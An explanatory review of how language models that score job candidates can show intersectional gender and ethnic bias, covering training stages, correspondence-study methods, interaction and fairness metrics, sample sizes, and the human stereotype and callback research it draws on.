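# Intersectional gender and ethnic stereotypes in language models that score job candidates

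## How a language model comes to score a job candidate

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue, compare or judge new text. Some employers use these models in resume screening, which narrows the applications to a short list for a recruiter to read. It is hard to say how many do. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, cite UK surveys in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a US professional society's estimate that about one in four organizations use automation or AI in hiring. Both figures include other software as well as language models.

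Using language models to score job candidates is a concern because they learn mostly from text that people wrote on the web. That text contains people's beliefs about each other, including beliefs about specific groups such as Black men or Asian women.

### Stereotypes and biased decisions

A stereotype is a generalized belief about a category of people, for example that women are caring. People hold some stereotypes knowingly and others without noticing. An intersectional stereotype is a belief about a combined group, such as Black women, and may include traits that people don't associate with either Black people or women in general.

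A biased decision is a difference in how candidates fare because of who they appear to be. Stereotypes often lead to biased decisions, but either can occur alone. A recruiter who thinks men are poor listeners may still treat everyone alike by hiring strictly on test scores. Another recruiter, whose manager has told her to advance more women, will produce a gender gap without believing anything about women. Both cases have counterparts in language models, although "belief" is a loose word for what a model has. Researchers can measure a model's associations, which are tendencies to connect certain words or traits with certain people, but they have to measure the effect of those associations on hiring scores separately.

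### Web text, pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large corpus. Dolma, one of the few large corpora open to inspection, holds 3.1 trillion tokens. Bone and colleagues point out that most leading models share some of their sources, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

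A language model can learn a stereotype without anyone intending it. If web pages mention crime near the names of Black men more often than near other names, a model that predicts those pages well has learned that pattern, along with grammar and geography.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. If it is given a resume and asked whether to interview the candidate, it may well continue with a second question or another resume instead of answering. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the usual order of post-training stages for Olmo 3, a model family whose developer publishes its training data. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, to make answers like the accepted one more probable.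 Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward signal makes the better ones more probable.

These later stages use much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe except for the reinforcement learning, uses 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs, many of them mathematics problems or ordinary chat. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used a language model to classify 110,295 safety-related examples from the Olmo 3 data, and found that 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. A model's reaction to a candidate's name can therefore come from at least two sources, the web and the much smaller set of texts that a developer uses to teach an assistant how to behave.

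Developers vary the training stages and their order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one model, Apertus 1.5, in which reinforcement learning comes before preference tuning, and an Olmo 3 variant that skips supervised fine-tuning. For a few such models, the developers have released a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can find the stage at which a behavior appears.

### From resume to decision

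Demetrius Williams, an invented candidate, applies for a job as a staff accountant. His resume lists a bachelor's degree in accounting, five years of bookkeeping at a furniture wholesaler, monthly account reconciliation, and Excel. Three other resumes are identical except for the first name, which is Latisha, Daniel or Kristine. A screening system can process any of the four resumes in several ways.

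One way is to measure how close the resume lies to the job description. It relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a document. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models that descend from Mistral-7B, a base model. Their developers had trained them further with a contrastive objective, which moves the embeddings of a query and a fitting document closer together and pushes the embeddings of ill-matched texts apart. The job description goes in with a short instruction to find resumes that meet the requirements, and comes out as a vector *d*. The resume comes out as a vector *r*. With both scaled to length one, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

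sim(*r*, *d*) = *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*d*ₙ

Wilson and Caliskan averaged this figure over ten wordings of the instruction and kept the top 10% of resumes for each job. Suppose Demetrius's resume scores 0.712 and the lowest-scoring resume kept scores 0.710. The first name is one word among several hundred, but it shifts the whole vector slightly, and a drop of 0.003 would eliminate the resume. Shifts of that size matter because the scores are so close together. In their data, resumes from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations.

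A chat model can instead return a number. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title of an entry-level position and a resume, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The model generates the score as it does any other text, by producing a likely continuation, and the scores cluster at multiples of five. Switching the name between Demetrius and Daniel might leave one resume at 80 but move another from 80 to 75. An average gap of half a point between two groups could therefore mean that one resume in ten moved by five points. Whether that change affects who gets a job depends on the employer's cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of the resumes in that experiment would have passed.

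The crudest method is to ask the model for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told models to act as a hiring manager, gave them a job posting and one candidate profile, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, with only "yes" or "no" allowed as an answer. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that a model returns whichever word it rates more probable. If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 for Daniel and 0.52 for Demetrius, both advance and the answers don't show the difference. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, only Daniel advances. A yes-or-no test therefore detects a name's influence only on borderline candidates, and the analysis is based on the number of pairs in which the two names received different answers.

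Some systems compare candidates directly. Bone and colleagues showed models two profiles and asked which candidate to call back. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had models rank four candidates at a time.

The method also determines which kind of training a study tests. The embedding models were further trained mainly to retrieve documents, whereas GPT-3.5 and the models that Gao and colleagues tested were post-trained as assistants, so a gap in one group of models is weak evidence about the other.

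### Names and other signals of identity

Nothing in the accountant's resume states his race or gender. A model can often infer them, because names appear in web text alongside other information about the people who have them. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported for themselves. The models were correct up to 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surname and place of residence. Their accuracy reached 86.7% when they also received details such as party registration. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports 90.4% accuracy for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash on US local officials when it was given their names and cities. But about 65% of the officials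 are White, which makes the task easier, and some of them may have appeared by name in the model's training data.

Models identify a candidate's group much less consistently from constructed resumes like those used in hiring experiments. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the candidate's group in each of 504 resume versions, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer. Each version appeared once with only a title and name, and once as a full profile that added pronouns, descriptive phrases and a clause about memberships and languages, such as the National Society of Black Engineers or fluent Spanish.

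| Group signaled | Identified from title and name | Identified from full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Hispanic | 83.9% | 99.7% |
| Asian | 81.2% | 99.1% |
| Black | 45.8% | 98.5% |
| Native American | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| White | 30.4% | 7.7% |

The models identified gender correctly from title and name in 99.9% of answers, though "Mr." and "Mrs." made this easy. For Black names, they answered "cannot tell" 52.1% of the time when identifying race. A hiring test that signals race by name alone may therefore find no gap because the model missed the signal, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that they did not measure how well their models picked it up. The "White" profile uses alumni networks and volunteer mentoring, which don't identify a candidate as White, so a comparison with that profile is to some extent a comparison with a candidate of no stated race.

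Identifying the group a name suggests when asked is also a different task from scoring a resume. A model may recognize a name as a Black woman's but give it no weight in the score, or its score may change in response to a name that it could not classify if asked.

Even with the name deleted, a resume carries information about identity through place of residence, education and choice of words, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025) explain in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They give the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges. Their earlier paper cites research in which women's resumes more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's "repaired" and "competed". *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites studies suggesting that employers also infer gender from resumes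 without names.

### The logic of the correspondence study

Because race is correlated with schooling, neighborhood and work history, the average scores of real Black and White applicants would reveal little about how a model treats race. Economists studying human employers faced the same problem and addressed it with correspondence studies, in which they send out matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and count the callbacks. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 with resumes they sent to employers in Boston and Chicago.

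The method works better on language models than on employers. A personnel office would notice if it received the accountant's resume four times under four names. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the other three, so a researcher can repeat the exercise on thousands of resumes. Gao and colleagues did this with pairs of profiles identical in education, work history, age and gender. An and colleagues instead built about 361,000 fictitious resumes by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from the features of 25,000 real ones, then assigned the names at random. These resumes need not match one another, but with so many of them the groups have the same qualifications on average, so a difference in average score has to come from the names.

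The design isolates the effect of a candidate's name, which is not quite the same as isolating race or gender, because names also suggest social class and some are rarer than others. Wilson and Caliskan kept the surname constant, choosing Williams because Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have it. They also chose White first names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in web text as the Black male ones, to mirror the US population. When they used equally frequent names instead, the direction of the racial preference reversed in most tests, so name frequency is a serious alternative explanation.

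Adding signals of gender beyond a name makes the name's own effect harder to isolate. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions of a resume adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", as letters of recommendation tend to do. Any gap between the versions therefore combines the effects of the name and the adjectives. To separate them, they needed an extra experiment on 300 resumes that paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording.

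### Two questions

The first question is whether a model's score varies with the combination of gender and ethnicity in a way that the separate gender and ethnic gaps do not reveal. With just the four copies of the accountant's resume, one can ask, for example, whether Demetrius scores as far below Daniel as Latisha does below Kristine. If the score does vary in this way, the second question is whether the variation comes from web text.

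A correspondence study can answer the first question for the models, names and resumes it covers, but not the second, because it varies the resume and not the model's training. Suppose Demetrius scores lower than the other three. The model may have learned from web text to associate names like his with unfavorable traits. Post-training may have raised the scores of women and of minorities in general while doing less for Black men. Or his name may be rare. Each of these would produce the same scores. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An et al., VoxDev, 2025) mentions both web text and developers' attempts at debiasing as likely contributors, but the experiment it describes cannot separate their effects.

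The direction of a gap also does not identify its source. When a model favors women or minority candidates, a likely explanation is that post-training overcorrected for bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis and adds that a clean test would need a base model and its post-trained counterpart with otherwise identical training data. Gao and colleagues favor a similar explanation because the direction of bias differs between older and newer models, but those models may also differ in their pretraining data.

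Comparing a model before and after post-training is a better way to trace where demographic preferences come from, but the results can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs and found small demographic gaps in the base models and much larger ones after post-training. The base models also barely responded to qualifications, so their gaps may be small only because they were not really assessing candidates. Post-training could have created the demographic preferences, or it could have taught the models to do the task, so that associations learned from web text during pretraining affected scores for the first time.

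*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a sharper design to trace the source of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of reasoning that psychologists study in people. It takes two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that differ in both their pretraining and fine-tuning data, and swaps the fine-tuning data between the two base models. It then checks whether each bias stays with the base model, which suggests it came from pretraining, or follows the fine-tuning data, which suggests it came from post-training. Using the same swap with the accountant's four resumes as the test material would directly address the second question.

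## How intersectional bias differs from single-axis bias

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against five Black women who had lost their jobs at a car plant in St. Louis. The company had laid off the most recently hired workers first, as its agreement with the union required. The women argued that although this policy did not refer to race or sex, it prolonged the effect of earlier discrimination, because they could not build up seniority while the plant refused to hire them.

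The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described the plant's hiring record in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, as a janitor. It kept women off most of the assembly line, citing a state limit of nine hours on women's workdays. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The plant hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

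The district court held that the women could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It saw no sex discrimination in the seniority system, partly because the company had hired women, all of them White, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The court also dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race discrimination lawsuit against the same company, although the plaintiffs had not brought a claim about race alone.

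In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used this case to argue that courts defined sex discrimination by what happens to White women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under those definitions, an employer that hires Black men and White women can be cleared of both kinds of discrimination even if it never hires a Black woman. Crenshaw called this a single-axis framework. The word "intersectionality" comes from her comparison of discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where an accident may involve cars from one direction or from several.

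The 1976 ruling is less important as law than its fame suggests. The appeals court did not fully accept its reasoning. It upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims mainly because the Supreme Court had just ruled that neutral seniority systems are lawful even when they perpetuate old discrimination. It also sent part of the case back to the lower court. Crenshaw cites a 1980 decision in which another appeals court protected Black women as a group.

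In Crenshaw's account, Black women's experience of discrimination is only sometimes distinct. They sometimes face the same discrimination as White women, sometimes the same as Black men, and often both together. Sometimes they face discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

The sociologist Deborah King (1988) had made a related objection a year earlier in *Multiple Jeopardy, Multiple Consciousness*. Activists had long used "double jeopardy" to describe the combination of racism and sexism. King complained that people took this to mean that each form of discrimination has a separate effect and that the effects simply add up. She proposed "multiple jeopardy", in which racism, sexism and class oppression multiply one another's effects.

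Her own income figures fit neither the additive nor the multiplicative formula. In 1984 the median income was $16,467 for White men, $9,448 for Black men, $6,949 for White women and $6,164 for Black women. White women were $9,518 below White men, and Black men were $7,019 below. Adding the two gaps predicts an income of minus $70 for Black women, while multiplying the two groups' ratios to White men's income predicts about $3,990. Black women had the lowest income, but their shortfall was smaller than either formula predicts.

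The pattern also changed with education. In 1979, Black women had lower median incomes than White women among those with a high school diploma or less, but higher median incomes among those with at least some college. King concluded that the relative weight of race, sex and class depends on the setting. A language model could likewise treat the same four names differently when screening for accountants than for warehouse workers.

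### Three claims that people run together

Phrases like "more than the sum of racism and sexism" can mean at least three things, each of which can be true without the others. They can mean that a particular combined group, such as Black women, fares worst, or that the group is subject to an intersectional stereotype. They can also mean that the gender and ethnicity effects interact, so that the gender gap among Black candidates differs from the gap among White candidates.

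The interaction has a simple formula:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

Each term is the average score or selection rate of one cell. Rearranging the formula gives the Black–White gap among women minus the Black–White gap among men, so it does not matter which attribute comes first. Here are three invented sets of average scores for the accountant's resume:

| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Women minus men | Black minus White | Interaction |
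|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 74 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Parallel | 74 | 72 | 71 | 69 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| One low cell | 74 | 74 | 70 | 74 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

In the crossed pattern, men and women both average 72, and so do Black and White candidates, so a single-axis test finds no difference. But White women score four points lower than White men, while Black women score four points higher than Black men. Black women and White men tie for the top score.

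In the parallel pattern, by contrast, Black women have the lowest score, five points below White men, but the gender gap is two points in both ethnic groups, so the interaction is zero. The two single-axis gaps account for the whole shortfall. This rules out intersectional bias in the narrow sense, but the system still has single-axis bias. A Black woman who misses a cutoff by four points loses the interview whether or not the effects interact, and Crenshaw counted the combined effect of race and sex discrimination as part of her subject.

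In the last pattern, the model gives three groups the same score and Black men a lower one. A single-axis analysis would show a two-point advantage for women and a two-point penalty for Black candidates. These averages are correct but misleading, because White women have no advantage over White men and Black women are not penalized relative to any other group.

The interaction alone would not show that Black men are the exception. Scores of 70, 70, 70 and 74, in the same order, also have an interaction of 4, but in that case Black women score higher than the other three groups. Any of the four groups can be the exception, so hiring studies need to publish all four averages. Crenshaw applies a version of this point to White men who sue for reverse discrimination. If their employer treats White women and Black men well, White men too have a claim only as a combination of race and sex. She knew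 of no court that had rejected their claims for that reason.

The way a study codes gender and ethnicity in its regression can also affect how readers interpret its results. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, warns about a common misreading. If researchers code women as 1 and men as 0, Black as 1 and White as 0, and include the interaction, the coefficient for women is the gender gap among White candidates only. For the pattern with one low cell, that regression gives 0 for women, −4 for Black candidates and +4 for the interaction. Coding each attribute as −0.5 and 0.5 gives 2, −2 and 4 for the same terms. A hasty reader of the same data could conclude from the first set of coefficients that the model has no gender bias and from the second that it favors women.

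Candidate scores cannot show whether the claim about the content of stereotypes is true. The psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau tested that claim by asking people which traits they associate with each group. A model can have learned an intersectional stereotype without its scores showing an interaction between gender and ethnicity. Such an interaction can also have other causes, such as rare names.

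### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Suppose a model calls back 40% of White men, 20% of White women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Women are called back at half the rate of men in both ethnic groups, so comparing ratios shows no interaction. Comparing differences shows an interaction of 10 percentage points, because women trail men by 20 points among White candidates and by 10 among Black candidates.

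Many studies of yes-or-no decisions use logistic regression, which compares odds (the chance of a callback divided by the chance of none). White women have 0.375 times the odds of White men, and Black women have 0.444 times the odds of Black men, which is a modest interaction. A study could report any of these three answers from the same callbacks without an arithmetic error.

King used the language of multiplication to make the broader point that forms of oppression depend on each other, which no single coefficient captures. If their effects literally multiplied, a comparison of ratios would show no interaction.

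Differences better measure how many candidates lose a callback, which is 20 in every hundred among White women and 10 among Black women, each compared with men of their own group. Ratios are better for comparing jobs with very different callback rates. I distrust any general rule for choosing between them. A crossed pattern doesn't depend on this choice, because it holds under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If Black women score above Black men while White women score below White men, the gaps run in opposite directions, and no ratio or logarithm will make them equal.

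The size and direction of the interaction in selection rates can depend on the cutoff, even when the scores stay the same. Suppose every resume receives exactly its cell's average from the parallel scores, which are 74 for White men, 72 for White women, 71 for Black men and 69 for Black women. A cutoff of 70 advances everyone except Black women, and the interaction is −100 points. A cutoff of 73 advances only White men, and the interaction is +100 points. A cutoff of 71.5 advances all White candidates and no Black ones, so there is no interaction. Real scores vary within each cell, which makes these changes less abrupt, but a study of scores and a study of callbacks can still give different results for the same model.

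### Impact ratios and fairness between subgroups

Auditors usually start from selection rates. US guidelines treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose four groups are the same size, and a system selects 60% of White men, 40% of White women, 40% of Black men and 60% of Black women. The selection rate is then 50% for men, women, Black candidates and White candidates, so both single-axis impact ratios are 1. Comparing the lowest rate among the four groups with the highest gives 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. New York City's audit rules for hiring software also require this comparison of combined groups.

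Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use a more extreme case, a classifier that accepts Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after drawing electoral districts to favor a party, but stress that it need not be deliberate. Ordinary machine learning methods produced similar violations in their experiments on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes later experiments in which common algorithms for removing bias often met their fairness targets for each attribute but still treated combined groups unequally.

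Kearns and colleagues propose that a fair classifier satisfy the following condition for every subgroup under examination:

(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

A smaller γ is a stricter standard. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, each cell holds a quarter of the candidates and its rate differs from the overall rate by 10 points, so the largest value is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. For the gerrymandered classifier, it is 0.125.

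The first factor in that condition gives small groups less weight. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that minorities are often the people who most need protection. In their example, a system accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The measure is 0.175 if the minority makes up half of the population but only about 0.007 if it makes up 1%, although each member of the minority has a 10% chance of acceptance in both cases.

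Their alternative, differential fairness, extends the 80% guideline to all combinations of attributes. For every outcome and every pair of cells *i* and *j*, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | cell *i*) / P(outcome | cell *j*) ≤ e^ε

Equal treatment gives ε = 0, and an impact ratio of 0.8 gives ε = 0.223. The rates of 60% and 40% give ε = 0.405. In the example from the objection to Kearns, ε between the majority and the minority is 2.08 regardless of the minority's size. The condition covers rejections as well as acceptances, so it can flag a system in which nearly everyone passes but one group fails several times as often as another.

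Kearns's definition includes group size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's selection rate with confidence. Foulds and colleagues have to handle that uncertainty differently. If a system selects none of the five Black women who applied, the raw ratio is zero and ε is infinite. One of their remedies is to add a small constant to every count. Adding 1 to both selections and rejections turns zero out of five into one out of seven, or 14%. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) addresses the same estimation problem for both definitions.

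Foulds and colleagues also prove that a limit on ε for the cells holds for gender and race separately. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, White women and so on, so it cannot lie outside their range. The gerrymandered classifier shows that a limit for gender and race separately may not hold for the cells, so testing only the single axes can miss bias against a cell.

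When intersectional groups differ in size, averaging over them can even reverse the direction of a gap. In an invented admissions example from the same paper, gender A is admitted at a higher rate than gender B within both race 1 (93.1% against 86.7%) and race 2 (73.0% against 68.8%). Overall, gender A's rate is lower (78.0% against 82.6%) because most of its applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. A hiring experiment can avoid this by making the groups equal in size, but an audit of real applicants can't control group sizes.

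Real applicants also differ in qualifications, and there is disagreement about how a fair system should treat those differences. On one view, a system is biased only if the disparities between groups exceed what differences in merit explain. Foulds and colleagues respond that unequal schooling, poverty and discrimination often produce those differences in merit, so a fair system should usually aim for similar outcomes. Correspondence studies avoid this dispute because they give all candidates the same qualifications.

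Neither definition measures the interaction. If callback rates are 40% for White men, 34% for White women, 34% for Black men and 28.9% for Black women, the impact ratio is 0.85 for both gender and race, and the system passes both single-axis tests. It fails the intersectional test because Black women receive callbacks at 0.72 times the rate of White men. But there is no interaction in the ratios, because 0.72 is the product of the gender and race ratios (0.85 × 0.85). An auditor has good reason to object to that outcome, but it is not evidence that the model treats Black women differently from what its separate gender and race gaps would predict.

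Kearns and colleagues studied cases where subgroups are too numerous to list. They proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard learning methods often succeed in practice. Two genders and six ethnic groups make only 12 subgroups, which are easy to check individually. The difficulty in hiring research is getting enough data for each subgroup.

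### Sample sizes and the number of tests

Suppose that an experiment scores *N* resumes, a quarter of them in each cell, and that scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The gender gap compares two averages from *N*/2 resumes each. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction combines four averages, each from only *N*/4 resumes:

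√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The estimate of the interaction between gender and ethnicity has twice the standard error of the estimate of the gender gap. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction as large as the gender gap requires four times as many resumes. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, an experiment needs about 3,100 resumes for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gender gap, and about 12,500 for a one-point interaction.

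Gelman's figure of 16 also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the gap, for example when women gain 0.75 points among White candidates and 1.25 among Black candidates. Detecting that half-point interaction would take about 50,000 resumes. The assumption suits an effect that varies only moderately between groups, but it overstates the sample needed to detect a penalty that falls on one cell. In the table's pattern with one low cell, the gender gap is 2 and the interaction is 4, so the larger effect offsets the larger standard error and both need the same sample. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases its sample-size advice on whether the interaction shrinks, eliminates or reverses an effect.

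A study that is too small can miss an interaction between gender and race or exaggerate its size. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a gap has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true value. With 3,100 resumes, an interaction estimate of zero has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 1.4 points. That is compatible with a gender gap of 0.3 points in one ethnic group and 1.7 in the other, so the zero estimate is weak evidence that gender and race effects simply add up.

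Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes how weak studies can seem to work when researchers find a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another and conclude that the groups differ. For example, the gender gap in scores might be 2.0 points among Black candidates and 1.4 among White candidates, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only the first gap passes the usual significance threshold of about two standard errors. But the gaps differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

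Experiments on language models can meet much of this need for large samples, because scoring another thousand resumes is cheap. Giving each resume all four names in turn also helps, because it removes the differences between resumes from the comparison. An experiment with 361,000 resumes in four equal cells, about the scale of the one by An and colleagues, could detect an interaction of a fifth of a point if the standard deviation were 10. But adding resumes helps little if each cell contains only a few names, because the result then depends on which names the researchers chose.

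Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which the court would not let a Black woman use statistics on all women or all Black employees to support her claim about promotions. Black women held between 0% and 2.2% of the first-level supervisory jobs. The court reasoned that promoting two more Black women would have brought them to the expected number, and found the evidence insufficient. When an employer has largely excluded a group, the group will tend to be too small to prove its exclusion with statistics.

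More groups also mean more tests. Four cells allow six pairwise comparisons, and 12 cells allow 66. At the conventional 5% threshold, about three of those 66 would look significant even if a model treated everyone alike, and a study of ten models would produce about 33 such results. Adding two age bands and disability status raises the number of cells to 48. Researchers can limit false alarms by naming a few comparisons in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each, which takes larger samples.

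The impact ratio has the same weakness, because it compares the highest and lowest cells, which are identified from the results. Suppose a model selects 35% of candidates regardless of group, and an auditor tests it with 100 resumes in each of 12 cells. Chance alone would typically spread the cell rates from about 27% to 43%, for an impact ratio near 0.64. The same 1,200 resumes split only by gender would typically give a ratio of about 0.94. The auditor would need around 1,800 resumes in each of the 12 cells, or more than 21,000 in total, to bring the typical chance ratio up to 0.9.

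## What people believe and how employers choose

To judge whether a language model reproduces human stereotypes, we need to know what those stereotypes are and how employers act on them. Psychologists ask people to describe groups defined by both gender and ethnicity, while economists and sociologists study employers' decisions through correspondence studies, which compare responses to fictitious applications. Neither kind of research has settled which combination of gender and ethnicity fares worst, so a model can match some human results and contradict others.

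### The traits people list

Ghavami and Peplau (2013), in *An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, asked undergraduates at a public university in southern California to list attributes of one of 17 groups in their own words. The groups were five ethnic groups, two genders and the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Black women.

They tested three hypotheses:

- Combined groups attract traits that people do not list for either component group.
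- The stereotype of an ethnic group resembles the stereotype of its men more than that of its women.
- Stereotypes of men and women in general resemble those of White men and White women more than those of other men and women.

The textbook chapter *Sexism and Stereotypes* (W. W. Norton) reprints some of the students' answers. The selection below shows stereotypes the students reported, not facts about the groups.

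| Ethnic group | Whole group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | criminals, athletic, loud | athletic, loud, quick to anger | loud, confident, have an attitude |
| Asian American | intelligent, good at math, shy | intelligent, nerdy, quiet | intelligent, quiet, shy |
| Latino | poor, uneducated, have many children | macho, poor, day laborers | feisty, attractive, good cooks |
| Middle Eastern | terrorists, Muslim, oppress women | terrorists, bearded, sexist | quiet, religious, oppressed |
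| White | high status, rich, intelligent | rich, intelligent, assertive | arrogant, rich, attractive |

Students linked some traits only to a particular combination of gender and ethnicity. They described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family-oriented housewives, but did not use those terms for Middle Eastern men or for Middle Eastern people in general. The ethnic stereotypes were mostly about men. Of the 15 traits that students listed most often for Black people, 12 were among the top 15 for Black men, but only 5 for Black women.

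The list of traits for women in general was closest to the list for White women, which shared few traits with the list for Black women. W. W. Norton also describes a study in which mostly White students rated people of different genders, races and ages. The usual stereotypes of assertive men and warm women fit the students' ratings of White people better than their ratings of Black people.

All the lists came from students at one university, and Di Stasio and Larsen (2020) point out in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace* that nobody had tested whether the lists hold for other people. A later study, cited by Bao and Gries (2024) in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, offers some support. Its participants most often chose "intelligent" for Asian men and "athletic" for Black men. A student can also know a stereotype without believing it. *Intersecting race and gender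 stereotypes* (2018) tested how stereotyping relates to prejudice in British and American samples. When the analysis included stereotyping of both Black men and Black women, only stereotyping of Black men predicted prejudice.

### Which group should fare worst

Psychologists have proposed several theories of how ethnicity and gender combine, and they imply different losers in hiring.

| Theory | Predicted to fare worst |
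|---|---|
| Double disadvantage | Minority women |
| Minority men as main targets | Minority men, in any job |
| Invisibility | Minority men if employers act on hostile stereotypes; minority women if employers overlook merit |
| Gendered ethnic groups | Among women, Black women in jobs seen as feminine; among men, Asian men in jobs seen as masculine |

Double disadvantage, which King criticized under the name "double jeopardy," predicts that ethnic minority women face one penalty for their ethnicity and another for their gender. This can hold only where employers penalize women, and in many occupations employers prefer them.

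The idea that minority men are the main targets comes from social dominance theory, which treats discrimination as largely a contest between men. Later work found that women can be just as biased against minority men, and attributed this to fear of sexual coercion rather than rivalry. Under both explanations, the ethnic penalty should be larger for men than for women.

The invisibility theory is based on whom people see as typical of a group. If they picture the typical Black person as a man and the typical woman as White, a Black woman seems atypical of both groups. Experiments have found that people are worse at remembering such individuals and crediting their contributions, which should hurt a job candidate. But people also apply the group's stereotypes to them less strongly, which may help. One experiment summarized by W. W. Norton found a crossed pattern, in which people penalized White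 women and Black men who led in a dominant way, but not Black women or White men.

The remaining theory is that ethnic stereotypes are themselves gendered. *Gendered Races* (Galinsky, Hall and Cuddy, 2013) found that people's stereotype of Asians was more feminine than their stereotype of White people, and their stereotype of Black people more masculine. Employers who want a candidate to match the supposed gender of the job would then treat the same person differently from one occupation to another. Black women would be at a disadvantage compared with other women in reception work, but less so, or not at all, in construction. If ethnicity and sex add up to an overall impression of masculinity, the worst matches would be a Black man in a feminine job and an Asian woman in a masculine one.

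It is unclear how far this theory applies to office work. Bao and Gries note that most of the supporting studies used faces, and that one without faces defined masculinity with words such as "muscular" and "burly", which describe traits few employers look for in an accountant. They also cite a study in which people saw East Asian men, but not East Asian women, as less masculine than other groups. Older research sorts stereotypes by warmth and competence instead, and finds that people rate Asians as competent but cold and Black people as low on both. If competence matters most for an accounting job, these stereotypes would lead Black candidates of both genders to do worse than Asian candidates.

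### Callbacks in the United States

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. They used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were far more common among one race, Black or White, than the other, and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. Resumes with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for resumes with Black names.

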